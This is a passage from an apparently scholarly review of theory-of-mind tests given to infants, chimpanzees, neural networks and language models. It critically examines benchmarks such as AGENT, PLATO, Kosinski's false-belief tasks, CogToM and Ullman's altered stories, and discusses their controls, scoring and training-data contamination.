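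Other kinds of model have done better. Hein and Diepold found in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* that a video transformer matched the infants more closely than the earlier recurrent networks, although its errors still revealed problems. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead uses a model that explicitly infers what each agent is like from its behaviour across trials.

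### A network and a planner

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches directly. The benchmark uses 3D animations in which an agent walks, jumps or climbs to reach objects. Its four scenarios test whether an observer understands preferences, efficient action, hidden obstacles, and the trade-off between an object's value and the effort of getting it. In the hidden-obstacle scenario, the agent jumps behind a screen, which then falls to reveal either a wall or nothing that would explain the jump.

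Adults rated how surprising the test videos were. Their average rating was higher for the unexpected video in every pair, while an individual adult's ratings ordered about 91% of pairs correctly.

One of the models, ToMnet-G, was an extension of ToMnet that predicted the agent's path. The other was a Bayesian planner with much more built in. It had a physics simulator and assumed that agents want objects and choose the path with the best balance of reward and effort. It rated a possible explanation of the agent's behaviour by

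likelihood of the observed path = exp(−0.2 × distance from the path that the explanation predicts).

Both models received the exact positions of everything in the scene. Shu and colleagues tested them on the kinds of trial used in training, and then on kinds left out of it.

| Trials left out of training | ToMnet-G | Bayesian planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 96% |
| One type of trial within a scenario | 65% | 94% |
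| A whole scenario | 71% | 94% |

The first row alone is misleading, because ToMnet-G appears to do about as well as people there. Even that result came partly from a shortcut. In two types of preference trial, the less desirable object was always behind the harder obstacle, and ToMnet-G got all of these right. When the obstacles were equal and only the preference could determine the answer, it scored 57% and 67%.

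ToMnet-G's most revealing failure was on trials where the surprising ending shows the agent passing through a wall. When it had not been trained on this type of trial, it got 5% right, nearly always rating the path through the wall as less surprising than the path around it. We would expect this if it had learned to predict a nearly straight path.

The planner's success shows that its assumptions are sufficient for the test. It doesn't show how a network, or an infant, could acquire them.

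### Surprise about objects

Violation-of-expectation tests began with physical events, and some of the best controls come from that work. In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022) tested a network called PLATO on five principles, including that objects move along continuous paths. In one video, a ball rolls behind a pillar, reappears, and rolls behind a second pillar. In the impossible version, the ball goes behind the first pillar and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap between them. By two and a half months, infants look longer at impossible events like this one.

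Piloto and colleagues made the impossible videos by cutting two possible ones at a frame they had in common and joining the beginning of one to the end of the other. Each set of two possible and two impossible videos therefore contains exactly the same frames, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A network that notices only sudden jumps cannot pass. Let I be the total prediction error for the two impossible videos and P the total for the two possible ones. The size of the effect is

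relative surprise = (I − P) / (I + P).

PLATO represents each object separately and predicts what each will do next. Its prediction error was higher for the impossible videos than for the possible ones on all five principles, after training on as little as 28 hours of video that never showed the test events. Comparison networks that represented the whole scene at once did no better than chance, even with more capacity.

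PLATO could hardly have learned the test from its training, but the researchers gave it substantial help. The dataset marked the outline of every object and matched each object's outlines from one frame to the next. PLATO therefore did not have to find the objects or keep track of which was which, but it still had to learn what happens to an object out of sight.

Newer video models learn without such outlines, and the results are mixed. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on more realistic scenes. Most performed at chance, while people were almost perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, Legris and colleagues, 2025) used the same benchmark to test a model trained on video from cameras worn by young children, which also had limited success. Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025) had better results with V-JEPA, a Meta model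 that predicts an abstract summary of the coming frames instead of their pixels. After training on large collections of ordinary video, it could distinguish several kinds of impossible event from possible ones.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested whether V-JEPA models' surprise scores reflect the impossible event itself. A surprise score usually averages the model's prediction error over the whole picture, so a model could pass because of something irrelevant in the background. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible and calculated a second score from those places alone.

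For an early version of a model trained on infants' head-camera video, the two scores disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of videos, or 28.7%. This disagreement matters little because the model did poorly on both scores, getting 44% of pairs right by the first and 47% by the second. A better example is a model trained by Su and colleagues, which got about 80% of the continuity pairs right when Xu and Cai used the whole picture, but only 54% when they used the place where the violation happened. Most of its apparent understanding of continuity seems to have come from elsewhere in the picture.

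The second score can also mislead. When an object vanishes, the empty background it leaves may be easier to predict than a moving object, so the impossible video can produce the smaller error even if the model predicted that the object would still be there. Xu and Cai suggest a similar explanation for some of their results but have not tested it. Piloto and colleagues' scoring method is less vulnerable to this problem because it adds up the errors over four videos in which the same frames appear equally often.

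### Food that a rival cannot see

Chimpanzees have a strict social order, and a dominant animal nearly always gets food that it and a subordinate can both reach. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello used this in an experiment in 2000. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) describes the experiment. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other from separate cages, with two walls in the space between them. Subordinates got more food when one piece was visible only to them, which suggests that they took account of what the dominant could see.

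A follow-up in 2001 tested whether subordinates also keep track of what a dominant has seen. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) describes its conditions. The dominant either watched the experimenter hide the food, missed it, or watched but then missed a later move to a new place. The subordinate always had a head start, so it had to choose before it could see where the dominant was going. Subordinates preferred food that the dominant had not seen hidden or moved. When the dominant missed the move, it had a false belief about where the food was, but a subordinate could succeed just by registering that the dominant had not seen the food in its new place.

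Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli objected in 2007 that such experiments do not separate theory of mind from simpler ways of solving the problem. A chimpanzee that has lived with dominant animals may have learned that they go for food they have been facing. It can use this rule to predict what they will do without any idea that they see or know things. This behaviour-reading objection resembles the question Bennett asked about Sarah in 1978. It is hard to answer because nobody observes a mental state directly. Any cue from which a chimpanzee might infer that its rival has seen the food, such as the direction of the rival's head, could also be linked in its memory to what rivals do next.

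One reply is to vary the situation enough that no single simple rule works. Michelson and colleagues describe a version with several lanes of hidden food and nine conditions in random order. A better reply, I think, is to use a cue that the subject has never seen affect anyone's behaviour. In 2015 Katja Karg and colleagues let chimpanzees discover that one object was see-through and another was not, although both looked opaque from a distance. The chimpanzees then had to judge whether a person behind such an object could see. They failed when tested on whether they followed the person's gaze, but succeeded when competing with the person for food. They could not have learned this from watching people behind those objects, so they probably drew on their own experience of looking through them.

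The objection applies even more directly to observer networks, because they are trained only to predict behaviour. But researchers know exactly what a network has experienced, which they can never know about a chimpanzee. They could let an agent learn from its own view that red screens are transparent and blue ones are opaque, while keeping every other agent away from the screens during training. They could then test whether the agent expects a rival to see through the red screens.

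### The feeding test with reward

In Aqeel Labash and colleagues' version, from *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the subordinate is a reinforcement-learning agent on a grid. It gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 for each step. The dominant never moves, so the subordinate has no behaviour to observe, only the dominant's position and direction.

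The researchers compared two ways of presenting the grid. A self-centred input shows everything relative to the agent and turns when the agent turns, while a map-like input always has north at the top. The agent's actions could also be self-centred ("forward", "left") or map-like ("north", "west").

They first removed the movement and trained the network only to classify whether the dominant could see the food. Accuracy on new arrangements passed 90% after four rounds of training with the map-like input, but reached only about 83% after twenty rounds with the self-centred input. When the agent had to go and get the food, however, only the combination of self-centred input and self-centred actions worked well. That agent took the food in 93% of the cases where it should have, and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it shouldn't have taken it. Both figures are necessary because an agent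 that never moved would score 100% on the second.

Labash and colleagues think a self-centred agent has an advantage because it can use simple rules such as "go forward if the food is ahead", while an agent with a map must first work out which way it is facing. So a poor result in the feeding test may reflect trouble with steering. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect from an agent's internal activity whether the dominant saw the food. This worked for three of the four kinds of agent, although only one kind did the task well. This is another case where competence and performance differ, and here the experimenters could measure both.

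Training rewarded the agent for the same behaviour that the test measured. The agent trained for 20 million steps, with at most 100 steps per episode, so it completed at least 200,000 episodes. The self-centred input had about 26,400 possible starting arrangements, so the agent saw each one at least seven times on average. The test then used all of them. Memory for particular arrangements may therefore have contributed to the 93%, though the results without movement show that a similar network could handle new ones.

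Labash and colleagues acknowledge the larger problem that Hare's chimpanzees had no training on the task. They suggest the name "level 0" perspective taking for success that comes only after extensive training on the test itself.

### Separating the lessons from the test

Michelson and colleagues propose a way around this. They reviewed 21 tasks from research on people and animals and worked out how to turn them into grid worlds, with competitive feeding as their detailed example. Before taking the feeding test, a subject would learn the separate facts it relies on: tiles can hide food, rivals take any food they see, and a closed door may be opaque or transparent. The test would include all the original control conditions. They also suggest training some agents with a material such as translucent glass and others without it, to find out what prior experience success depends on. Their 2021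 paper is a plan and does not report whether agents trained this way would pass.

The Animal-AI Testbed already applies the same principle to tasks that do not involve other minds. Its 900 tasks are based on animal experiments and take place in a 3D arena. In a 2019 competition, entrants trained their agents in the arena without seeing the tests. Some tests were about object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. For instance, an agent might see a reward roll behind a wall and have to go there to find it.

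In 2022, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave a selection of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared their results with those of 30 of the agents, which were reinforcement-learning agents from 2019. The agents did significantly worse than the children on object permanence but similarly on basic navigation, so their trouble was not just with moving around the arena. In 2024, another group used language models to control the agent in the same environment, and children still did better.

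The result also matters for theory of mind, because an agent that loses track of a hidden object cannot work out that someone else is wrong about where it is. A failure on a false-belief test in such an arena might therefore reflect poor object tracking rather than difficulty reasoning about beliefs.

### Helping someone who is mistaken

In 2009 David Buttelmann and colleagues tested toddlers' understanding of false belief by observing how they helped an adult. The adult puts a toy in one box, and someone else moves it to another. The adult then struggles to open the first box, which is now empty. If the adult missed the move, the adult presumably wants the toy, and going to the second box would help. If the adult saw the move, the adult must want the first box open for some other reason. Children of 18 months tended to help differently in the two cases.

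*Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to a grid with coloured keys and doors. An actor sees its target door, then goes to collect the key with the goal of returning to the door. As soon as it has the key, the doors swap positions. An assistant that can see the whole grid may tell the actor what to do, though doing so carries a penalty, and the actor always follows the instruction.

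The assistant uses an observer network to predict the actor's goal and next move. The simpler version works out the best move for that goal and intervenes only if the actor seems about to do something else. The other version learns by reinforcement when to help. Nguyen and colleagues compared ToMnet with their own design, Trait-ToM, in which the actor's past behaviour sets some of the prediction network's weights. Actors with either kind of assistant succeeded more often than actors alone. Trait-ToM led to more successes than ToMnet, and with it the assistant that learned by reinforcement also needed to help less often.

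Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that a better understanding of false belief leads to better help. Their other results suggest that Trait-ToM's assistants may instead have helped better because they had a better idea of what the actor wanted. On a direct test of how a swap changes an actor's path, the two observers were almost equally good. For actors with the smallest field of view, the kind in the helping test, their predictions correlated with the truth at 0.929 (ToMnet) and 0.936 (Trait-ToM). The gap was larger when they predicted what an actor was currently trying to do. For actors that search intelligently, ToMnet scored 76% and Trait-ToM scored 82%.

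Both observers had also trained in worlds that could contain swaps, and the reward taught the learning assistants to be useful in this very task. An assistant that sees the whole grid, knows the goal and has an obedient partner can guide the actor to the right door without considering what the actor believes. It needs the actor's beliefs mainly to decide when to keep quiet, so the number of successes is a poor measure of whether it takes them into account. A better test would include a true-belief control in which the actor sees the doors swap. An assistant that takes account of beliefs should stay quiet in that control, avoiding the penalty for helping, and step in when the actor has missed the swap.

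## Theory-of-mind stories given to language models and to people

Most theory-of-mind tests for older children and adults are short stories followed by questions. Researchers can give these to language models almost unchanged, and can give people the same items. Because the classic stories and their answers are widely available online, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts little weight on any single positive result. Researchers therefore write new stories, though these can still follow the same pattern as the old ones.

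### Forty tasks and their controls

Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the study that started the argument, gave eleven models 40 new false-belief tasks. It appeared as a preprint in February 2023, and PNAS published a much revised version in 2024. Half the tasks were moved-object stories like the one about Sally and Anne, and the other half used a container with a misleading label. In one of the container stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside, so she should think it holds chocolate.

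A model could pass this item by assuming that characters are always wrong or by repeating the label. To catch such shortcuts, Kosinski added three true-belief controls to every task, changing as little of the story as possible.

| Version | What happens | What Sam should believe |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the wrong label and doesn't look inside | Chocolate |
| Open container | Sam looks inside, then reads the wrong label | Popcorn |
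| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn |
| Informed character | A cousin tells Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | Popcorn |

He then made a copy of each of the four versions with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped, which gave eight stories per task. After each story the model completed two sentences, one about what was really in the bag and one about what Sam would tell a friend she had found. He counted a task as solved only if all 16 completions were right. A model picking between the two words at random would solve a task about once in 65,000 tries.

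In the moved-object stories, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. In the controls, John watches the move, or Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark puts the cat back in the basket. The phone call is particularly useful because it detects a model that relies only on whether John left before the move. It is also rather easy, because the story states that John believes Mark.

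The small and older models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3's davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. GPT-4 solved 18 of the 20 tasks with labelled containers and 12 of the 20 with moved objects.

Kosinski also fed GPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time and checked its completions after each. When Mark moved the cat, the model's answer about the cat's location changed to the box, while its answer about where John would look remained the basket. This is the kind of separate record of the cat's location and John's belief that was hard to establish for ToMnet, although it comes from a single story with a very familiar plot.

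Davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in their original form. That fell to 60% when Kosinski corrected flaws in the stories, and to 20% when he added the controls. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still reports early figures for this model, 93% accuracy and the level of a nine-year-old, although its final score was below the average for three-year-olds.

Kosinski treats the second fall as a sign that the controls exposed superficial strategies in the older models. They may have, but the scoring rule could have produced most of the fall by itself. Without controls, a model had to get one story and its reversed version right. With them, it had to get four such pairs right. If every pair were equally hard and errors were independent, a model that passed 60% of single pairs would pass all four with probability

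0.6^4 ≈ 0.13,

which is lower than the 20% that davinci-003 achieved. Errors tend to cluster in particular stories, and that would make the expected fall smaller, so the controls may still have been somewhat harder. Separate scores for the controls would answer the question better than the combined score does.

The scoring rule also complicates the comparison with children. Kosinski reports that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds, but he didn't test any. He took their average from an earlier analysis of 178 studies, which scored children less strictly than he scored the models. In his first moved-object control, John watches the move, goes out and comes back. Children between about four and eight often fail true-belief stories of this kind, so six-year-olds might have scored well below 75% under Kosinski's rule.

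Kosinski considered three explanations of GPT-4's success: memory of similar stories, surface patterns in the wording, and tracking what the characters believe. He thought the first two probably accounted for some of the answers. But he argued that adapting a remembered solution to the controls and reversed versions would itself take something like theory of mind. He hypothesized that the ability emerged as a by-product of learning from language, which often describes people with differing beliefs. He left readers to decide whether a model that can do this has theory of mind or only behaves as though it does. The abstract of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (PNAS, 2024) uses the more cautious phrase "ToM-like ability".

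Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied that it was too early to attribute theory of mind to the models. They suspect that developers had trained the newer models on similar tasks, but their only evidence is the sudden rise in scores. They also ask for stories with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects. This request is harder to dismiss, because Kosinski's 40 tasks follow only two basic plots.

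### Five tests and 1,907 people

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, collected their own human data and tested more than false belief. In 2023 they gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each model took every test in 15 separate chats. Of the 1,907 people in the whole project, 250 took part in the main tests, about 50 per test, and the rest took part in follow-up experiments.

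Besides false belief, the tests covered irony, faux pas, hints (working out what a speaker is indirectly asking for), and "strange stories" (explaining why a character says something untrue). The table shows how each model scored relative to people.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same, near perfect | Same, near perfect | Same, near perfect |
| Irony | Higher | Lower | Lower |
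| Hints | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Strange stories | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Faux pas | Lower | Lower | Higher |

The false-belief row is the least informative. GPT-3.5 did as well as people here, though it solved only 20% of Kosinski's tasks. The control may partly explain this. In Strachan and colleagues' true-belief stories, the second character moves a different object, so the first character should still look in the original place. This control detects a model that names whichever location the story mentioned last, but a model that always names the original location passes both the true-belief and false-belief stories. The researchers say that their newly written items are a weak safeguard for false belief because these stories have such a regular structure.

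The results on the faux pas test were odd. GPT-4, the best model, did worse than people, while LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the worst, did better than them. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The question that counted was whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer to such questions was always no.

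GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could tell that Jill would feel hurt. Asked what Lisa knew, they usually answered that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of their 349 responses said that the speaker did know. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The models could not infer what the speaker knew.
- They could think of the right answer but could not rank it above the alternatives.
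- They could tell which answer was likeliest but would not commit to it.

The first follow-up changed the question to whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 now got every item right, which fits the third explanation. But "didn't know" was still the correct answer every time, so a model that always gave that answer would also have scored perfectly.

The researchers wrote stories with three alternative endings. In one story, Michael, who used to be an awkward boy who wrote poetry, meets a former classmate, Amanda, at a school reunion. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes the boy won't be there. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the third, she asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, so she evidently knows who he is. A subject who follows the story should give different answers for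 different endings. Another 900 people answered one item each, and their answers varied with the ending as expected.

GPT-4's answers changed in the same direction, but it remained more cautious than people even with the new question. It declined to choose in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral stories, compared with 28 of 303 for people. When the ending implied that the speaker knew, GPT-4 still declined in 17 of 90 responses, while nobody in the human group did. The original failure therefore looks more like one of performance than of competence. It is debatable whether it was a failure at all, since the curtain story doesn't specify what Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training against unsupported statements made the model cautious, but they could not test this.

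LLaMA2-70B's success mostly came from a bias. It chose "didn't know" more often for faux pas than for neutral endings, so it picked up something from the stories, but it did not distinguish neutral endings from those that implied knowledge. It also reported that somebody had said something they shouldn't have in every story, including those without a faux pas. Always giving that answer would earn full marks on a test made up entirely of faux pas.

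### Beliefs about beliefs

Adults can also follow what one person thinks another person thinks. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models can follow such chains. The paper came out in January 2026, but the researchers ran the models in 2023 and January 2024, so its results date from the same period as Kosinski's.

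The researchers counted the subject's own mental state as the first order, so "I think that Sally believes the chocolate is in the basket" is second-order, and each further nested mental state adds an order. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words. Each story came with ten true-or-false statements about mental states, from second to sixth order, and ten factual statements of matching length. Half of the statements of each kind were true, so Google's LaMDA, which answered "true" to all of them, scored 50%.

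For the models, the researchers did not wait for a written answer. They read off the probability of each possible next word and calculated

P(true) = p("true") / [p("true") + p("false")],

adding together the different capitalisations of each word. An answer counted as "true" if this was above 0.5. The table shows the percentage of mental-state statements that the two best models and the human group got right.

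| Order | Flan-PaLM (Google) | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Third | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Fourth | 79 | 73 | 82 |
| Fifth | 77 | 82 | 98 |
| Sixth | 71 | 93 | 82 |

According to the abstract, GPT-4 exceeds adults at the sixth order, and *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) repeats the claim. But the original paper's statistical test showed no significant difference at that order, and a significant difference in favour of people at the fifth (p = .012). Each row is based on only 14 statements, which subjects answered under four conditions, giving 56 results. At the sixth order GPT-4 got 52 of these right and people got 46, a gap that one or two statements could account for.

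People also did better at the fifth order than at the fourth. Street and colleagues suggest that a separate mental process may take over at the fifth order. They checked the fourth-order statements for problems and found none, but with so few statements, ordinary differences in difficulty seem a more likely explanation.

The "people" column also doesn't show how well a typical adult does. More than 29,000 people took part, each judging one statement, and the researchers recorded only the majority's answer in each condition. Suppose every adult has a 0.7 chance of judging a statement correctly. The majority answer of about 50 such adults would be right more than 99% of the time, so a group whose members score 70% would appear in the table as nearly perfect. GPT-4's overall score of 89% is therefore more impressive than it looks, because the 90% for people is the score of majority answers.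 On the sixth-order statements that the majority got wrong, though, the answer key may have been wrong.

The factual statements help to distinguish the ability to understand minds from the ability to understand long sentences. GPT-4 got 94% of them right and people got 97.5%. Both did somewhat worse on statements of similar length about mental states.

### What equal averages leave undecided

A human comparison group shows which items are hard or ambiguous and whether only machines fail them. For example, Strachan and colleagues gave people altered false-belief stories on which GPT models had done badly, and people also failed half of them. Equal average scores for a model and a group of people are harder to interpret. If six-year-olds answer correctly 75% of the time, three in four may understand false belief while the fourth does not. GPT-4, which scored 75%, is a single subject that solved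 some tasks and failed others with the same structure.

Fifteen chats with GPT-4 are more like one person taking the test fifteen times than like a sample of fifteen people. A significant difference between GPT-4 and people shows that this model would probably differ from people again on these items, but it isn't evidence about language models in general.

An average score also hides which items were missed. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 items right. If the same things are hard for both, they might fail the same 20 items. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect both to fail only 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 of the same items. The totals are identical in either case, but the overlap is evidence about whether the person and the model solve the items in the same way.

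*ToMBench* (2024), a set of eight kinds of task, shows that an overall score can hide differences between tasks. People averaged 85.4% and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points lower, but GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief items. The researchers warned against inferring human-level ability from such a result and proposed requiring consistent performance across tasks.

### Forty-six kinds of task

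By that criterion, the most useful recent study is the much larger *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026). It adapted or invented 46 kinds of task, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English, and tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. It asked each four-option question five times, with the options in different orders, so that a preference for, say, the first option would not help a model.

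Over those two years, average accuracy rose from between 45% and 55% for the Llama-2 models to more than 80% for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba. On the types of task used in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy clustered between 90% and 100%, so those benchmarks can no longer separate good models from very good ones.

The models were strongest on emotions, desires and non-literal language. They were weakest on perception, such as working out what a scene looks like from someone else's position. Their median score on perception was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the models tended to choose particular wrong options, perhaps those describing the scene from the viewpoint given in the text. The human annotators had no such trouble with the perception tasks and agreed on every answer.

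Tong and colleagues also ordered some tasks by when children master them. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions, which children learn late, but only 62% on the see-know task, which tests whether the subject understands that people know what they have seen. Children usually master this task much earlier. The researchers infer that the models simulate theory of mind from patterns in text, without the grounding in perception that children have.

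The unusual order is good evidence that the models acquired these skills differently from children, but weaker evidence that they lack the skills they did badly on. Tong and colleagues told every model to answer directly with the letter of an option. Working out another person's view takes several steps, and a model that could do it in writing may fail when it has to answer at once. Testing the models on the same items with room to write out their reasoning would show how much of the weakness comes from having to answer at once.

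The human baseline is also weak. It measures how often two annotators agreed, not how many items ordinary people get right, and the annotators were trained graduate students who helped decide the answer key. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, also wrote many of the items. When its original answer differed from the annotators', the researchers revised or dropped the item, which may have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong.

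### People and models in the same games

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) replaced stories with games in which the subject has to outguess an opponent. The study tested 251 people and ran models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek 2,099 times between August and October 2025. Neither this study nor *CogToM* includes models from the second half of 2026. Scores had been rising so quickly that newer models may not share the weaknesses of GPT-5 or GPT-5.1.

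In the inspection game, the subject plays an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when an inspection is coming and shirking otherwise. A program plays the employer, learning from the employee's choices and accounting for how its own choices will affect what the employee expects.

GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round and people about 27, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, mainly because it shirked almost every time. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing, it earned 27.8. This looks like another case where a model has an ability but doesn't use it unprompted.

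The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash are a reason for some caution about that reading. The same instruction raised its earnings from 14.2 to 22.4, but its predictions were worse than chance, so it can't have earned more by predicting well. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped just by getting the model to change its choice more often.

GPT-5 and people earned about the same, so the researchers tested whether they also played the same way. They fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to the choices. In one model, the player learns only from rewards. In another, the player predicts the opponent's next move, and in a third, the player also considers how the opponent will react to the player's own choices. The third model fitted best for both people and GPT-5. When the researchers simulated new games with the fitted models,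 the simulated people switched choices in 48% of rounds, close to the 46% observed in real people. The simulated GPT-5 switched in 43% of rounds, while the real one switched in 53%. The best-fitting model therefore missed something about GPT-5's play that the average score did not reveal.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. The ideal player reasons exactly one step further than the opponent. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated, while GPT-5 did better. GPT-5 outperformed people against all three programs.

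However, the conditions were not quite equal. GPT-5 had no time limit and received a list of the last ten rounds before every move, while people had three seconds and relied on memory. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list would have made the comparison stronger. They also found that how often players reasoned at the right depth did not correlate significantly with their scores in any group, including GPT-5. GPT-5's extra points may therefore have come as much from the written record as from better reasoning about what its opponent was thinking.

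## Altered stories and matched controls

Other researchers have altered Kosinski's stories in more varied ways than he did in his own controls. Their versions have revealed some striking failures in language models, but a changed detail can also make a story harder for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

### A transparent bag

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered stories from the first version of Kosinski's study and tested them on GPT-3.5 (davinci-003, from November 2022), which had done best on the originals. In the story about Sam and a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", he kept the misleading label but changed the bag to transparent plastic.

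If the model works out Sam's belief from what she can see, its answer should change to popcorn. If it has learned that characters in stories about wrong labels believe the label, its answer should stay the same. The original story is still necessary, because a model that always names the real contents would pass the altered one.

| Story | Belief tracking | "She believes the label" | "She believes the truth" | GPT-3.5's answer |
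|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag she can't see into | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate (99%) |
| Transparent bag | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |

The percentages are the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". They fit the label rule, but the model did not follow that rule consistently. When the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, the model gave popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%. Ullman had first reported "chocolate" for this sentence too, and later traced the difference to an accidental double space in the story. The model was not tracking beliefs reliably if a stray space could change its answer.

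GPT-3.5 also answered "chocolate" when a trusted friend had told Sam about the popcorn (97%), and when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In another version Sam cannot read, and the model gave chocolate 98%. That failure is less clear-cut because Sam can't see into the bag in this version, so she has no reason to believe it contains either chocolate or popcorn. The best answer is that she doesn't know.

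Ullman made similar changes to the story in which John leaves a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 still completed "John thinks that the cat is in the" with the original container when the containers were see-through (94%), and when Mark had phoned John about the move (97%). It made the same mistake when the cat sat on the containers instead of in them (97%). In the most telling version, almost the only change was that the question was about Mark. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, even though he had moved it himself.

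Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but cannot multiply 213 by 261. It has probably memorised the simple answers, and it would be silly to score it 99%. This is a good argument if nothing else is likely to have caused the failure. That is easier to believe for the question about Mark than for the see-through containers.

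### Better on the original, worse on the copies

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) ran a wider stress test, giving 15 models six kinds of social reasoning task. One was a new set of 183 questions that combined Kosinski's stories with true-belief controls and alterations like Ullman's. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintended hints from its owner.

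The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories, but 0% when the containers were see-through and 0% when the object was on the containers instead of inside them. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two alterations.

GPT-4's score of zero means that it chose the wrong container every time. Guessing between the two containers would be right half the time, and davinci-002 scored not far above that. A simpler explanation than a lost ability is that GPT-4 had learned the standard plot more thoroughly, and so gave the standard answer more reliably, even in stories where that answer was wrong.

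But GPT-4 was right 83.3% of the time when someone had told the character about the move. A model that always named the original container would have scored zero in this condition too. GPT-4 apparently took into account what the characters had been told, but not what they would see when they came back.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the failures. People rarely write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may favor answers that give a story a twist, even when the character sees the cat and so knows where it is. Training models to be helpful may also lead them to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that the character can't read. A person might make either assumption, and neither has much to do with understanding beliefs.

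The researchers conclude that the models' abilities are not robust, and their results support this well. They also say that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. That standard is too strict, since it would also rule out the many five-year-olds who pass false-belief tasks but fail true-belief ones.

### Test items in the training data

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included the theory-of-mind tests from earlier studies, so the model may have memorised their wording. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4 trained on some test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks. They also found that models tended to do best on the oldest tests,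 which could be a sign of contamination, though researchers have also been making their tests harder.

Researchers can detect contamination by altering a story so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. But this works only until the altered stories end up in the training data too. Ullman worried that if he supplied a systematic way of generating variations, models would be trained on the results. In a footnote he apologised to future researchers, because models would probably be trained on the variations in his paper as well.

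Nobody outside the company can check most models for contamination. OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its training data is public. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, searched this data for traces of the false-belief items they planned to use. They found seven copies of web pages from the archives where the items are stored. None contained the items, because the program that collected the pages had not saved the part that displays the data.

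This rules out memorization of those particular stories, but the models could still be relying on a learned pattern. The items still follow the Sally-Anne plot, which must have appeared many times in the models' training data.

### What the word "thinks" suggests

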